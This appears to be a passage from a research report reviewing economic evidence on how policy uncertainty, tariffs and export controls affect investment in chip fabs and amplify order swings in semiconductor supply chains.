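In theory, uncertain rules can either delay or hasten investment in a fab, and which happens more often is an empirical question. Economists have studied thousands of ordinary companies, and most of these studies have found that investment falls when policy becomes harder to predict. Wind farms and copper mines are exceptions, and in some respects they resemble fabs more closely than the average company's investments do. There is very little evidence on chipmakers themselves.

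### How economists measure policy uncertainty

Researchers can't observe what managers expect of future rules, so they use proxies, the best known of which is a count of newspaper articles. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched ten large American newspapers from 1985 onwards for articles that contain "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". They divided each paper's monthly count by the number of articles it printed that month, put the ten papers on a common scale, averaged them, and set the mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100.

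The method gives results similar to those of human readers. Students following a 65-page manual read 12,000 articles and produced an index that had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's quarterly figures. Requiring all three kinds of word also filters out much political news that isn't about economic uncertainty. American newspapers printed more than 8,000 articles about the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only 1 per cent of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index showed no large spike.

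The index covers everything from health care to interest rates, so it can misstate the uncertainty chipmakers face. A dispute over the federal budget can double the index without affecting them, while an obscure licensing rule might upset their plans without being covered in general newspapers.

Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019), in *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, narrowed the subject to trade and measured it in three ways. They counted articles in seven newspapers back to 1960. They searched the transcripts of companies' quarterly earnings calls for trade words such as "tariff" close to words such as "risk" or "unclear", which gives each company its own score. And they estimated how unpredictable American tariffs had been, using the equation

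τ(t) = (1 − ρ)μ + ρτ(t − 1) + e^σ(t) × ε(t)

where τ is the average tariff rate, μ its long-run mean, ρ its persistence and ε a random shock. The term e^σ(t) is the typical size of a surprise in that quarter, and it can itself rise and fall.

These measures can give different results. In 2017 and 2018, companies and newspapers discussed trade uncertainty far more than before, but the tariff equation showed no substantial rise because average tariffs had changed only modestly. A measure based on actual tariffs reflects volatility but not threats, so it would not reflect a bill such as the MATCH Act until Congress passed it.

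In a 2017 article, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão studied how the threat of higher tariffs affected Chinese exports to the United States around 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization. Until then, Congress could have withdrawn China's normal tariff rates each year, and much higher rates would have applied automatically. The tariffs actually applied barely changed, but the gap between them and the threatened tariffs shows how much exporters of each product stood to lose. They concluded that the end of this threat accounted for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

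The gap between the current tariff and the threatened one is a good measure for chips because it is specific and visible in advance. A chip that enters duty-free under the threat of a 25 per cent tariff has a gap of 25 points. But removing a threat both reduces uncertainty and lowers the average tariff that firms expect, so the estimate combines the two effects. Handley and Limão also studied the decision to enter a foreign market, which usually costs far less than building a fab.

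### What happens to ordinary companies

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared companies' capital spending with Baker and colleagues' index. According to a CFA Institute summary (2016), a doubling of the index was associated with a fall of about 8.7 per cent in investment rates. The association was significantly stronger for firms whose investments are harder to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts, and for firms that depend more on government spending.

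The effect also lasted. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, puts the average delay at two years and mentions a fall in corporate investment of as much as a third during the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath. Policy can't explain all of that fall, because banks were also failing and businesses were losing customers. But Gulen and Ion found that their result holds under many controls for general economic uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on election years alone.

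Baker and colleagues tried to separate policy from the business cycle by comparing companies with each other. They used quarterly accounts of 21,636 listed American firms from 1985 to 2012, and measured each firm's exposure to policy by the share of revenue that its industries earn from the federal government. Their regression removes anything that affects all firms equally in a given quarter, such as a recession. What remains is roughly

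change in investment rate = −0.032 × change in log(index) × government share of revenue

From 2006 to 2012 the logarithm of the index rose by 0.856. For a firm that earns a quarter of its revenue from the government, the formula gives a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2 per cent. For a firm that earns 2 per cent of its revenue from the government, the drop is a negligible 0.05 points. By this measure, most chipmakers would appear almost unaffected by policy, even if they need many export licences.

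For the economy as a whole, Baker and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each series from recent values of all the series. A 90-point rise in the index, equal to the increase from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012, preceded a fall in total investment of up to about 6 per cent. But policy uncertainty tends to rise when the economy is already doing badly. Adding a survey of consumer confidence to the equations reduced the estimated fall in industrial production by between a third and a half, depending on the order of the variables.

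They offer three possible explanations for this pattern. Policy uncertainty may cause the slump, worsen a slump that had another cause, or coincide with bad news that the other variables miss. They think the third is hard to reconcile with their company-level results, which is reasonable, although those results come mainly from firms that sell to the government.

Trade policy gives a closer comparison with chips. Caldara and colleagues followed 1,482 American-listed companies in farming, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018. They estimated

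log k(t + h) − log k(t − 1) = β(h) × trade uncertainty(t) + controls

where k is a company's capital stock and h runs from zero to four quarters. When a company began to discuss trade uncertainty, its capital hardly differed at first from that of a company that didn't. After four quarters it was about 2 per cent lower.

A company that normally invests a quarter of its capital stock each year would have had to cut one year's investment by 8 per cent to reduce that stock by 2 per cent. But only 13.2 per cent of companies mentioned trade uncertainty in 2018, up from 2.8 per cent in 2017, and Caldara and colleagues calculated that this increase lowered American business investment by about 1 per cent. Using economy-wide equations, they estimated a fall of 1 to 2 per cent for about a year.

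Managers may also mention tariffs because business is bad and they want something to blame. The result held with or without controls for a firm's market value and cash, which only partly addresses this worry, since managers know more about their prospects than those figures show. However, mentions of trade policy without words of uncertainty had a smaller and less precisely estimated effect. Across 42 industries, the new tariffs of 2018 also had no statistically significant effect on investment growth after controlling for uncertainty. This is some evidence that uncertainty about tariffs hurt investment more in 2018 than the tariffs themselves did, though the regression explained only about an eighth of the differences between industries.

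VoxChina's *Anxiety or Pain?* reports that trade uncertainty since 2018 also lowered Chinese companies' investment, research spending and profits. *Economic and Policy Uncertainty, Export Dynamics, and the Value of Agreements*, by Carballo, Handley and Limao, finds that uncertainty hurt American exporters between 2003 and 2011 in countries without a trade agreement with the United States and in industries where protection could rise furthest. *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Handley and Limao, explains that an agreement can help even if tariffs are already zero, because firms wait when tariffs might rise, and an agreement makes a rise less likely.

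A cut of 8.7 per cent in TSMC's planned capex for 2026 would be about $5.4 billion, and a cut of 1 to 2 per cent would be roughly $1 billion. TSMC raised the same plan by $8 billion between the start of the year and July, so the average effect of doubling policy uncertainty is smaller than one company's revision to its plan over half a year. TSMC would still buy a fair number fewer machines, but the effect would be very hard to detect in the spending figures.

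The results for 2018 are only a rough guide to the tariff changes of 2025 and 2026. Those changes came during an AI boom, and the companies with the most reason to discuss chip tariffs often had the most orders to fill. If a researcher repeated Caldara and colleagues' regression for those years, the boom could hide a real effect or even make uncertainty appear to raise investment.

### Wind farms that hurried

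Congress repeatedly let a tax credit for American wind farms expire and then renewed it. The credit paid a farm for each unit of electricity it produced over ten years, but only if the farm started production before the expiry deadline. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, documents that developers rushed to meet these deadlines, above all the one in 2012. Farms that met a deadline kept the credit for their full term, so it worked much like a construction grant that might soon disappear.

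Chen built a model in which each developer decides every year whether to build and secure the credit or wait for better and cheaper turbines. To infer developers' beliefs, he first estimated their costs from later years, when the government had announced the credit's schedule well ahead. He then attributed any rush before earlier deadlines that costs didn't explain to doubts about renewal. He estimated that developers deciding in 2011 saw about a 30 per cent chance of renewal.

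He then simulated the same industry as if renewal were certain. New projects in 2011 fell by 52.7 per cent, and the delayed farms entered about three and a half years later. Over the whole period the number of farms was roughly the same, but total capacity was 6.3 per cent higher because more developers built after turbines had improved. Uncertainty had therefore made investment earlier and slightly smaller, as in Nagy and Kort's model.

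These results depend on strong assumptions. Chen assumes that developers would have taken any lapse in the credit as permanent, and that their building costs changed smoothly, so that no other cause of a rush coincided with a deadline. Still, the 2011 effect is so large that small errors in the model are unlikely to explain all of it.

Another simulation helps distinguish the effects of strict rules from those of unpredictable ones. Chen let developers learn whether the credit would be renewed before they made their decisions, but left the average chance of renewal unchanged. This achieved only 14 per cent of the welfare gain from removing the uncertainty altogether. The other 86 per cent came from raising the expected value of the credit. Most of the harm one might attribute to uncertainty therefore arose because developers expected less support on average. The same could easily be true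 of a chipmaker that complains about unpredictable subsidies.

Chipmakers are less able than wind developers to rush a project to meet a deadline. A wind farm takes three to four years to plan but only six to nine months to build, so a developer that already has permits can often finish in time. A chipmaker that learns of a deadline a year ahead may have time to break ground but not to start production. A rule that requires only the start of construction could therefore lead chipmakers to start building fabs sooner, while one that requires output would help only projects already under way.

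### Copper mines that opened sooner

Construction time has the opposite effect in the copper industry. In *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, Marmer and Slade (2018) used data on 340 American copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986 to test Bar-Ilan and Strange's theory that uncertainty can lead firms to start projects sooner when they take a long time to build.

The paper compares the year in which each mine's owner probably decided to build, two years before production began, with the three years before that. It measures uncertainty by how much copper prices had varied over the preceding three years. Owners were more likely to go ahead when prices had been volatile. On the paper's estimates, volatility one standard deviation above average raises the chance of a decision to build in a given year from about 25 to 29 per cent. The 25 per cent reflects the study's design,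 in which each mine has one year of building and three of waiting. The same increase in volatility also lowered the copper price at which owners were willing to build by roughly a tenth of the average price.

Marmer and Slade tried many other specifications, with different construction times and controls for wars, cartels and new technology, and the sign never changed. They also fitted a full version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. In the fitted model, more uncertainty raises the price that an average mine requires up to a certain point, then lowers it. About 58 per cent of the observations lay beyond that point.

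This study is the best evidence that long construction times can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty, but it concerns prices, not policy, and a new export rule may last far longer than a price boom. The model also implies that an owner who left could recover about 97 per cent of the investment, which Marmer and Slade themselves find puzzling. The owner of a fab would surely recover less, which makes starting early riskier.

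In addition, every mine in the sample eventually opened, so the study can show that uncertainty changed opening dates but not whether it stopped some projects altogether. Slade's own 2015 study, which used industry-wide data, found that fewer copper mines opened in years of high uncertainty. Both findings could be true if volatile prices speed up projects already being planned but lead investors to put their money elsewhere instead of into new ones.

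Other studies of single projects have mixed results, and Marmer and Slade suggest that the kind of project explains much of the difference. Uncertainty significantly reduced the drilling of American oil wells and the expansion of refineries, which are fairly quick or incremental investments. Results for new oil fields varied with the model used. This suggests that uncertainty may discourage chipmakers from adding tools to an existing fab more reliably than it discourages them from building at a new site.

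### What exists on chipmakers

Research on chip policy has mostly examined one measure at a time. *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, by Zhuo and Tiew, cites a study of how stock markets reacted when the United States banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. It also cites a study by Han and colleagues that used patents to trace how far American and Chinese technologies had separated, and examined how American export restrictions affected the performance and innovation of Chinese firms in the targeted supply chains.

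Such studies can show what a ban costs the companies it hits, but not whether an *unpredictable* ban costs more than a steady one.

It is hard to do better by comparing firms before and after a policy change. Zhuo and Tiew argue that American and Chinese chip rules now change so often, and overlap so much, that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one rule. The method becomes less informative as policy becomes more volatile. Zhuo and Tiew therefore built a model of the industry and used it to simulate policies that did not exist at the time.

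Their data cover chip orders from 2004 to 2015 and the capacity of individual fabs. In the model, buyers invite bids from manufacturers that offer the technology they need, and the winner can charge a little less than the price at which the next-best rival would take the order. Producing in Taiwan costs about 9.4 per cent less than producing in North America, but a manufacturer saves almost 8 per cent by being in the same region as its customer. They examined how TSMC's profits would have changed if it had built Fab 14, a large plant in Taiwan, in the United States instead.

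| Policies in force | Fab 14 in Taiwan | Fab 14 in the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 72.1 | −1.8 |
| US export controls | 67.8 | 66.3 | −1.6 |
| Chinese tax exemptions | 70.6 | 68.8 | −1.8 |
| Both | 65.0 | 63.4 | −1.6 |
| Both, plus a US import tariff | 65.0 | 70.9 | +5.9 |

*TSMC's simulated total profit from 2004 to 2015, in billions of dollars. Some differences don't match because of rounding.*

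The American site would also have cost $1.2 billion more to build and equip. Subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act, about $1.3 billion, would have covered that extra cost but not the lower profits, and only the tariff made the American site worthwhile.

The result depends on conditions that no longer fully hold. North American fabs filled only 6 per cent of orders in those years, so American buyers had little choice but to pay the tariff, and a single new American fab could win a great deal of business. Zhuo and Tiew also assume that buyers order the same number of chips whatever the price. Buyers of AI processors might order fewer if prices rose, since chips make up so much of a data centre's cost.

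In every simulation the policies are known and fixed, and TSMC builds the same fab on the same date. The model therefore tests the effect of strict rules on location, but it can't show whether uncertainty delays a fab. Miao's 2024 model, which Zhuo and Tiew also describe, includes the risk of trade disruption but lets companies adjust their capacity freely at any time. This removes the irreversibility that gives a chipmaker reason to wait.

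The simulated profits can still help estimate how much waiting might be worth. After accounting for the extra building cost and the subsidies, the American site is $1.5 billion less profitable than the Taiwanese one without a tariff and $6 billion more profitable with one. TSMC would be indifferent between the two sites if it put the chance of a lasting tariff at 20 per cent. At that probability, the expected loss from choosing the wrong site is $1.2 billion whichever site TSMC picks, and at any other probability the better choice has a smaller expected loss. Waiting a year to learn the outcome is therefore worth at most $1.2 billion, before subtracting the cost of the delay.

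TSMC's simulated profits average over $6 billion a year, so delaying a large new fab by a year could plausibly cost more than it would save. This rough calculation uses undiscounted totals and leaves out the risk of a ban that makes a fab unusable. But it suggests that a pending tariff may well influence where a chipmaker builds without giving it much reason to delay.

Even the effect on location may be modest for AI chips. Fab 14 would have lost little from an American site before about 2010, when it made advanced chips, mostly for American buyers. Nearly all the losses without a tariff, and the gains with one, would have come later, when its technology had aged and cheaper rivals could make the same kind of chips. A fab contributes most to AI compute in its first years, when its chips are among the best available.

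### What a credible test would need

Estimates from thousands of firms describe the average company, so they may not apply to the handful of unusual companies that advanced AI chips depend on. Measuring the effect on those companies directly is hard because there are so few of them. If ordinary swings in demand make a chipmaker's yearly investment vary by 20 per cent around its trend, a researcher comparing exposed with unexposed companies would need about 165 independent observations to detect a policy effect of 8.7 per cent. This assumes the usual standards of a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. Five large chipmakers provide only 50 yearly observations in ten years, and these aren't independent because the same booms and busts affect all five companies.

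Tracking projects instead of companies would help, because a company's yearly capex mixes decisions about new projects with repairs and payments for orders placed long before. For each planned fab or expansion, a researcher could record when the company approved it, ordered its machines and installed them. The data would have to include plans that companies quietly dropped, since a sample of only completed fabs would have the same weakness as the copper study.

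The uncertainty must also come from something other than demand. Baker and colleagues propose using close elections with large consequences. For chips, a useful case might be a bill whose passage is in real doubt or a court ruling on a tariff, provided the outcome affects some projects much more than others. The researcher would have to decide which projects are exposed before the event, for example from the share of their tools that need a licence, so that a project isn't counted as exposed merely because its company later complained.

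A threatened ban makes a company's prospects worse on average as well as less certain. To separate these effects, researchers need to know what companies expected. Surveys could ask them how likely they think each outcome is and what they would build in each case. If investment recovers once the outcome is known, even when the news is bad, the company was probably delaying investment until the decision. If it recovers only after good news, the expected strictness of the rule may be enough to explain the earlier drop.

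Finally, the test has to include competitors. If a rival takes the machines that one chipmaker gives up, comparing the two overstates any effect on world capacity. To measure the effect on AI compute, researchers would need to add up machines and finished wafers across all producers for at least the two to five years that new capacity takes to arrive.

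## Supply-chain data and simulations: why orders swing more further up the chain

The studies of business investment treat each company separately, but companies in a supply chain are linked by their orders. A small change in what final customers buy can become a large change in orders for a supplier several stages away. This bullwhip effect could make a modest policy shock much more harmful. For example, a tariff that slightly disrupts sales of AI servers might cause large swings in orders for chipmaking machines.

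Researchers usually measure the effect with the bullwhip ratio:

B = Var(orders placed with suppliers) / Var(demand from customers)

A company with a ratio above 1 amplifies variation in demand, one with a ratio below 1 smooths it, and one with a ratio of 1 passes it on unchanged. The ratio compares variances, which are squared quantities, so a ratio of 4 means that orders typically stray twice as far from their average as demand does. Ratios multiply along the chain because each company's orders are its supplier's demand.

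### Four causes

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) shows that the effect can arise even if every buyer behaves sensibly. It starts with a shop that orders each week exactly what it sold the week before, so its orders vary no more than its sales. This is the best policy if past sales don't help predict future ones, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed time, placing an order costs nothing and the price never changes. Dropping these conditions one at a time produces the four causes: forecast updating, shortage gaming, batching and price changes.

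Suppose a server maker waits four months for processors and forecasts its monthly sales by averaging the past twelve months. One month it sells 12 more servers than usual. Its forecast rises by one server a month, so it needs four more processors in stock or on order to cover the wait, and it orders 16 extra processors instead of 12. A year later the unusual month drops out of the average, and it orders four fewer than it sells. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, derived how much this adds to the variance:

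B ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here L is the lead time and p is the number of past periods in the average. This version assumes that demand is independent from one period to the next, and it is exact if the buyer holds no safety stock. For the server maker, with L = 4 and p = 12, the ratio is about 1.9.

Three such stages in a row multiply the variance by about 6.7 if each company forecasts from the orders it receives. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, also applies the formula to a chain in which every company can see what the final customers buy. The calculation then adds the lead times instead of multiplying the ratios, and the variance of orders at the third stage is 5.0 times that of final demand. Sharing sales data would therefore remove only about 30 per cent of the extra variance.

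A rule change could affect both L and p. If planners stop relying on sales data more than six months old because of a new export control, p falls from 12 to 6, and the ratio rises to 3.2 per stage and from 6.7 to 33 over three stages. If a licence instead adds two months to the wait at one of the three stages, the three-stage ratio rises from 6.7 to 8.9. These figures only illustrate the formula, but they suggest that losing confidence in old data could amplify order swings more than a longer wait would.

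The extreme case is a stock target that follows current demand, in effect an average over a single period. *The Bullwhip Effect in End-to-End Supply Chains* (Ehm, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes this practice in the car industry, where companies often set their target as a number of weeks of demand. A customer that uses 100 chips a week and wants three weeks' stock holds 300. If its use doubles, the stock falls to 100 by the end of the week while the target rises to 600, so it needs 500 chips at once, five times its usual order. If its use halves, deliveries stop for some weeks. Ehm and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Infineon, recommend fixed stock targets during disruptions. Companies rarely hold AI processors in stock like this during a shortage, so the example applies more to the ordinary chips that servers and chipmaking machines also need.

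Buyers who expect a shortage have another reason to order too much. Suppose ten cloud companies each need 100 units, but the supplier can make only 800 and divides them in proportion to orders. If each company orders 100, each receives 80. If one orders 129 while the others order 100, it gets all it needs and the rest get about 78. If all ten order 129, each receives 80 again, but the supplier's orders now total 1,290 units, although the companies need only 1,000.

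Lee and colleagues proved that buyers in such a position will order more than they would if supply were unlimited. Fear of a shortage is enough to start this gaming, so a proposed export ban might inflate orders even if legislators later reject it. Ulrich, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains*, call the inflated part of an order "tactical demand" and describe how it spread through the chip industry during the COVID-19 shortage. In one retail supply chain, runs on scarce goods raised the measured bullwhip effect by only 6 to 19 per cent. A cloud company probably loses more by missing a generation of AI chips than a shop does by running out of a product, so it would have a stronger reason to inflate its orders.

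Chipmakers also buy machines in batches, since they equip a whole production line at a time. Suppose four chipmakers share a toolmaker, and each needs ten machines a year on average but orders 20 every second year. If two order each year, the toolmaker receives orders for 40 machines annually. If they choose their years independently, orders still average 40 a year, but with a standard deviation of 20. If all four order in the same year, the toolmaker receives orders for 80 machines one year and none the next. Lee and colleagues proved that ordering in the same year always produces the most variable demand. A subsidy deadline or the start date of a tariff could cause this by giving every chipmaker a reason to order at the same time.

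Changing prices have a similar effect even with one buyer. In Lee and colleagues' example, a buyer fills its stock to 100 units while the price is low. When the price rises, it orders nothing until the stock falls below 30. Tariffs change prices in this way, and a surge in orders before a tariff followed by a slump may leave total purchases unchanged.

### Machines swing more than chips

Orders for machines would be volatile even if everyone shared perfect information. A chipmaker with 100 tools that replaces 10 a year has to order

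orders = (growth rate + replacement rate) × number of tools

A chipmaker has 100 tools and replaces 10 of them each year. If it expects demand for its chips to grow by 20 per cent, it orders 30 tools: 20 to expand and 10 to replace old ones. If it expects growth of only 5 per cent, it orders 15. Its orders halve although demand for chips still rises. Economists call this the accelerator, and it can operate again one stage further up the chain. A toolmaker equipped to build 30 tools a year that now sells 15 needs no new equipment of its own.

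A policy that lowers expected growth from 20 to 15 per cent would cut this chipmaker's tool orders by a sixth, whether the policy is stable or volatile. A fall in tool orders is therefore not evidence of uncertainty, even if it is far larger than the loss of chip sales. The accelerator is also weaker in a boom. The same five-point slowdown, from 50 to 45 per cent, cuts tool orders from 60 to 55, or by about 8 per cent.

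Toolmakers face both the accelerator effect and the bullwhip effect. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) compared yearly changes in spending on personal computers, chips and chipmaking equipment from 1995 to 2001, and described toolmakers as flooded with orders one year and short of work the next. Spending figures like these can't show how much each effect contributes. The distinction matters because better forecasts would reduce only the bullwhip effect.

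### How large the effect is in company accounts

Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, looked for amplification in the accounts of 4,689 listed American companies from 1974 to 2008. Accounts don't record a company's orders, so Bray and Mendelson used production, calculated as the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory. The variance of production was on average 15.8 per cent higher than that of demand, a bullwhip ratio of 1.16. The median ratio was only 1.07, and 35 per cent of companies did not amplify demand.

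The average ratio was 1.29 for makers of electronic equipment and 1.28 for makers of industrial machinery. Teradyne, which makes chip-testing machines, had a ratio of 1.64. Three stages with a ratio of 1.29 each would roughly double the variance, while Chen and colleagues' formula, with the lead times above, gives a variance 6.7 times as large.

Real companies may amplify less because changing production is expensive. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a company weighs the cost of holding the wrong amount of stock against the cost of having too much or too little production capacity. If capacity mistakes cost much more, it smooths production. Fabs fit this description well because they already run around the clock and, as Ulrich and colleagues point out, the industry can produce more only by building new ones. Measures based on production can therefore miss swings in orders. A fab that has sold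 all its output produces the same number of wafers whether its order book doubles or halves, as long as some customers are still waiting.

A 2007 study by Gérard Cachon and colleagues found much less amplification. According to Bray and Mendelson, it covered 75 American industries, of which only 39 amplified demand. The other 36 did not, largely because companies spread production for predictable seasonal peaks over the year. With seasonal variation removed, 61 industries amplified demand. Swings at different companies also partly cancel out in industry totals. When Bray and Mendelson grouped the companies in their own sample into progressively broader industries, the average excess fell from 15.8 per cent to 5.5, then 1.2 and finally −1.7 per cent.

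Industry averages from calmer times probably understate how much a broad policy shock could affect total chip capacity. Normally, one chipmaker can take the machines that another gives up, so their swings can cancel out. But a tariff or export control can make several chipmakers change their plans in the same direction in the same month, and those swings would add up.

Chip companies appear to amplify demand swings more than other companies do. The ratio averaged 2.77 across 238 chip companies between 2010 and 2020. It was higher for companies that waited longer for supplies and lower for larger companies, so TSMC's may well be below average. A few companies with extreme ratios can also raise such an average considerably. In Bray and Mendelson's data, the mean excess was more than twice the median.

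*Supply chain cash-flow bullwhip effect* (2024) reports larger ratios for companies whose demand is more strongly autocorrelated, meaning a good quarter tends to follow another. Lee and colleagues' model helps explain this. A buyer that expects a change in demand to last should revise its forecast by more, and a long lead time enlarges the resulting order. If the same holds for policy, a rule that looks permanent should move orders more than one that companies expect officials to reverse. Frequent reversals could then make each new announcement less disruptive, as long as planners regard it as temporary.

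Giving companies more notice might not prevent the swings. Bray and Mendelson estimated that 51 per cent of the amplification from unpredictable demand came from changes companies noticed less than a quarter ahead, but 30 per cent from changes they noticed more than three quarters ahead. They also found that the average excess fell by a third after 1995. None of these studies measures policy uncertainty, so they can't show how much of the chip industry's higher ratio comes from changing rules.

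### Soft orders for chipmaking machines

Terwiesch and colleagues followed 3,031 orders for machines that one of the world's largest chipmakers placed with 78 toolmakers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost $1.4 million on average, and some cost as much as $10 million.

Two years or more ahead, the chipmaker told its suppliers what it expected to need. These "soft orders" weren't binding, so it could move the delivery date or cancel. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted the machine. Toolmakers generally needed longer than that, so they could deliver on time only if they began work while the order was still a forecast.

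These forecasts were poor. Only 53.2 per cent of soft orders became firm orders, and the changes to an order's requested delivery date added up to 3.76 months on average. In one case the chipmaker first asked for a machine to be delivered at the end of December 2000, then moved the date to mid-September, to mid-August and back to mid-September. The machine arrived on 30 October.

Some revisions were unavoidable, because the chipmaker kept learning about demand and about how much its existing machines could produce. But it also had a reason to exaggerate its needs, because one late machine can leave the rest of a production line idle. Industry observers at the time estimated that an hour's delay in installing capacity cost more than $100,000. If the chipmaker ordered too much and later cancelled, its suppliers could not check whether it had really needed the machines when it ordered them.

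Terwiesch and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if the chipmaker forecast honestly and the toolmaker started early, but each can gain by doing otherwise. They cite a 2003 study by Morris Cohen and colleagues, who found that when the two sides deal only once, the chipmaker's forecast is too high and the toolmaker starts production late. Cohen and colleagues also used toolmakers' production decisions to estimate the costs behind them.

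Waiting can be quite rational for the toolmaker. If c is the chance that the chipmaker cancels, starting before the firm order pays only if

(1 − c) × cost of delivering late > c × cost of a cancelled machine

At the 46.8 per cent cancellation rate in these data, delivering late would have to cost at least 88 per cent as much as a cancelled machine. If the chipmaker cancelled only one soft order in ten, that threshold would fall to 11 per cent.

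Terwiesch and colleagues could test whether the chipmaker and its suppliers responded to each other's past behaviour, because they dealt with each other repeatedly. When the chipmaker moved an order's date by a month, delivery took about a week longer. When it had moved its other recent orders by a month more on average, an order took about five days longer to deliver, even if its own date had not changed.

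Cancellations mattered most when toolmakers were busy. During an upturn, the estimated delay rose from about 20 days for a chipmaker with no recent cancellations to 91 days for one that had cancelled 45 per cent of its orders, or about 1.6 days per percentage point. During a downturn, it rose only from about 8 to 14 days. This makes sense because a toolmaker with a full order book can give a production slot to a more reliable customer.

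The chipmaker was also more likely to cancel orders with suppliers that had delivered late. In the kind of statistical model Terwiesch and colleagues used, their coefficient of 0.190 means that each unit of lateness raised the probability of cancellation by at most about 5 percentage points, not the 19 points they inferred for a week's lateness. The chipmaker's retaliation therefore seems to have been real but modest.

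The study controlled for price, new technology and congestion at each toolmaker, so full factories alone don't explain the late deliveries. But the chipmaker may have kept changing its plans for the machines that were hardest to build. The data cover a single, unusually powerful buyer during a boom and the start of a bust. They include delivery dates but not when toolmakers started work, so the late starts are a plausible inference.

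Policy could easily cause the same revisions. A chipmaker waiting for an export licence may move its delivery dates several times, and one that loses a subsidy may cancel. A toolmaker might forgive a cancellation that a government forced on its customer, since it isn't a sign of dishonesty. But an unsold machine costs the toolmaker just as much, so it still makes sense to start building later when the risk of cancellation is higher.

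### Simulations with long lead times

A simulation can show what happens when a supply chain has several consecutive stages with long lead times. Arief (2026) used *deepbullwhip*, an open-source program for such simulations, to model four stages of a chip supply chain over three years. In the simulation, each company orders enough to bring its stock up to a target, and demand jumps after two years.

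| Stage | Lead time | Bullwhip ratio | Ratio for the chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 2 weeks | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| Assembly and testing | 4 weeks | 1.84 | 2.1 |
| Foundry | 12 weeks | 10.81 | 22 |
| Wafer and materials supplier | 8 weeks | 37.56 | 838 |

*Results for one simulated history of demand. A foundry is a fab that makes chips for other companies.*

With more realistic forecasts at the distributor and 1,000 different histories, the variance ratio for the whole chain averaged 427. At that ratio, the materials supplier's orders would typically stray about 21 times as far from their average as final customers' demand does.

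Lead times greatly affected how much orders swung. In the first simulation, cutting the foundry's lead time from 12 to 8 weeks lowered the ratio for the whole chain from 838 to about 90, while removing all amplification at the distributor lowered it only to 748. When Arief lengthened all four lead times by 50 to 100 per cent, the ratio reached about 180,000. If this pattern holds even roughly, a licence procedure that delays deliveries at the slowest stage would make orders swing far more than one that affects distributors.

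These ratios depend heavily on how the simulated companies forecast. Every company above the distributor forecasts from only the past eight weeks of orders. If the week between orders is counted as part of the lead time, Chen and colleagues' formula gives the foundry a ratio of about 9.5, close to the simulated one. If the foundry averaged a full year of orders instead, the formula would give 1.6. A foundry that plans three months of production from two months of orders would be badly run, and real chipmakers also use customers' long-term plans.

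Arief then replaced the artificial demand with 60 months of worldwide chip sales from the industry's statistics organisation, WSTS. The average ratio rose from 429 to 66,076. He attributes the increase to sudden changes in the real data that simple artificial demand doesn't reproduce, including the trade-war downturn of 2019 and the pandemic surge of 2020 and 2021.

That comparison is a useful warning that models with well-behaved demand may badly underestimate swings in orders. But the figure of 66,076 is hard to take literally. Global chip sales measure what chipmakers sold to their customers, so they may already include inflated orders and stockpiling. Treating those sales as final customers' demand counts some of the amplification twice.

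The simulated suppliers can also fill orders of any size. This rules out shortage gaming, which would make orders more volatile, but it also removes the capacity limit that keeps a real fab's production from following every order. Both omissions are serious for AI chips, whose suppliers have been short of capacity for years.

### From volatile orders to less capacity

Whether volatile orders reduce output depends partly on whether customers will wait. Suppose a toolmaker can build 100 machines a year and receives orders for 60 in odd years and 140 in even years. If customers wait, it builds 60 machines in the first year and 100 in every year after that, because it builds the 40 left over from each even year in the following odd year. If customers cancel the orders it can't fill within the year, its output alternates between 60 and 100, and on average a fifth of its capacity goes unused.

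A long order queue such as ASML's protects the supply of machines, because a chipmaker that postpones its order shortens the queue without leaving ASML's factory idle. The same drop in orders would do more harm to toolmakers with spare capacity, or at the end of a boom, when many customers cancel together.

If toolmakers and chipmakers mistake inflated orders for real demand, they build too much capacity, and buyers of AI chips enjoy lower prices for a few years. But once cancellations have left suppliers with unsold machines, they may assume the next boom is exaggerated too and wait for firm orders before adding factories or training staff. The bullwhip effect might then cause a shortage several years after the orders that set it off.

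That last step is an inference that none of these studies tested. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how long toolmakers took to deliver individual machines, not how much they invested in their own factories. If frequent rule changes raised a chipmaker's cancellation rate by 20 percentage points during a boom, the estimate by Terwiesch and colleagues implies that its machines would arrive about a month later. That is a small part of the two to five years it takes to bring new capacity into use. A larger effect would require toolmakers to hold back their own expansion as well, or chipmakers to wait for several late machines one after another.

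### Making orders more believable

Lee and colleagues suggest that suppliers in a shortage should divide their output according to customers' past purchases instead of their current orders, so that customers gain nothing by exaggerating their orders. This works less well for AI chips, because a company that is growing quickly would get too few, and an incumbent might get more than it can use. Suppliers can also share how much capacity they have, so that customers don't hoard against an imaginary shortage.

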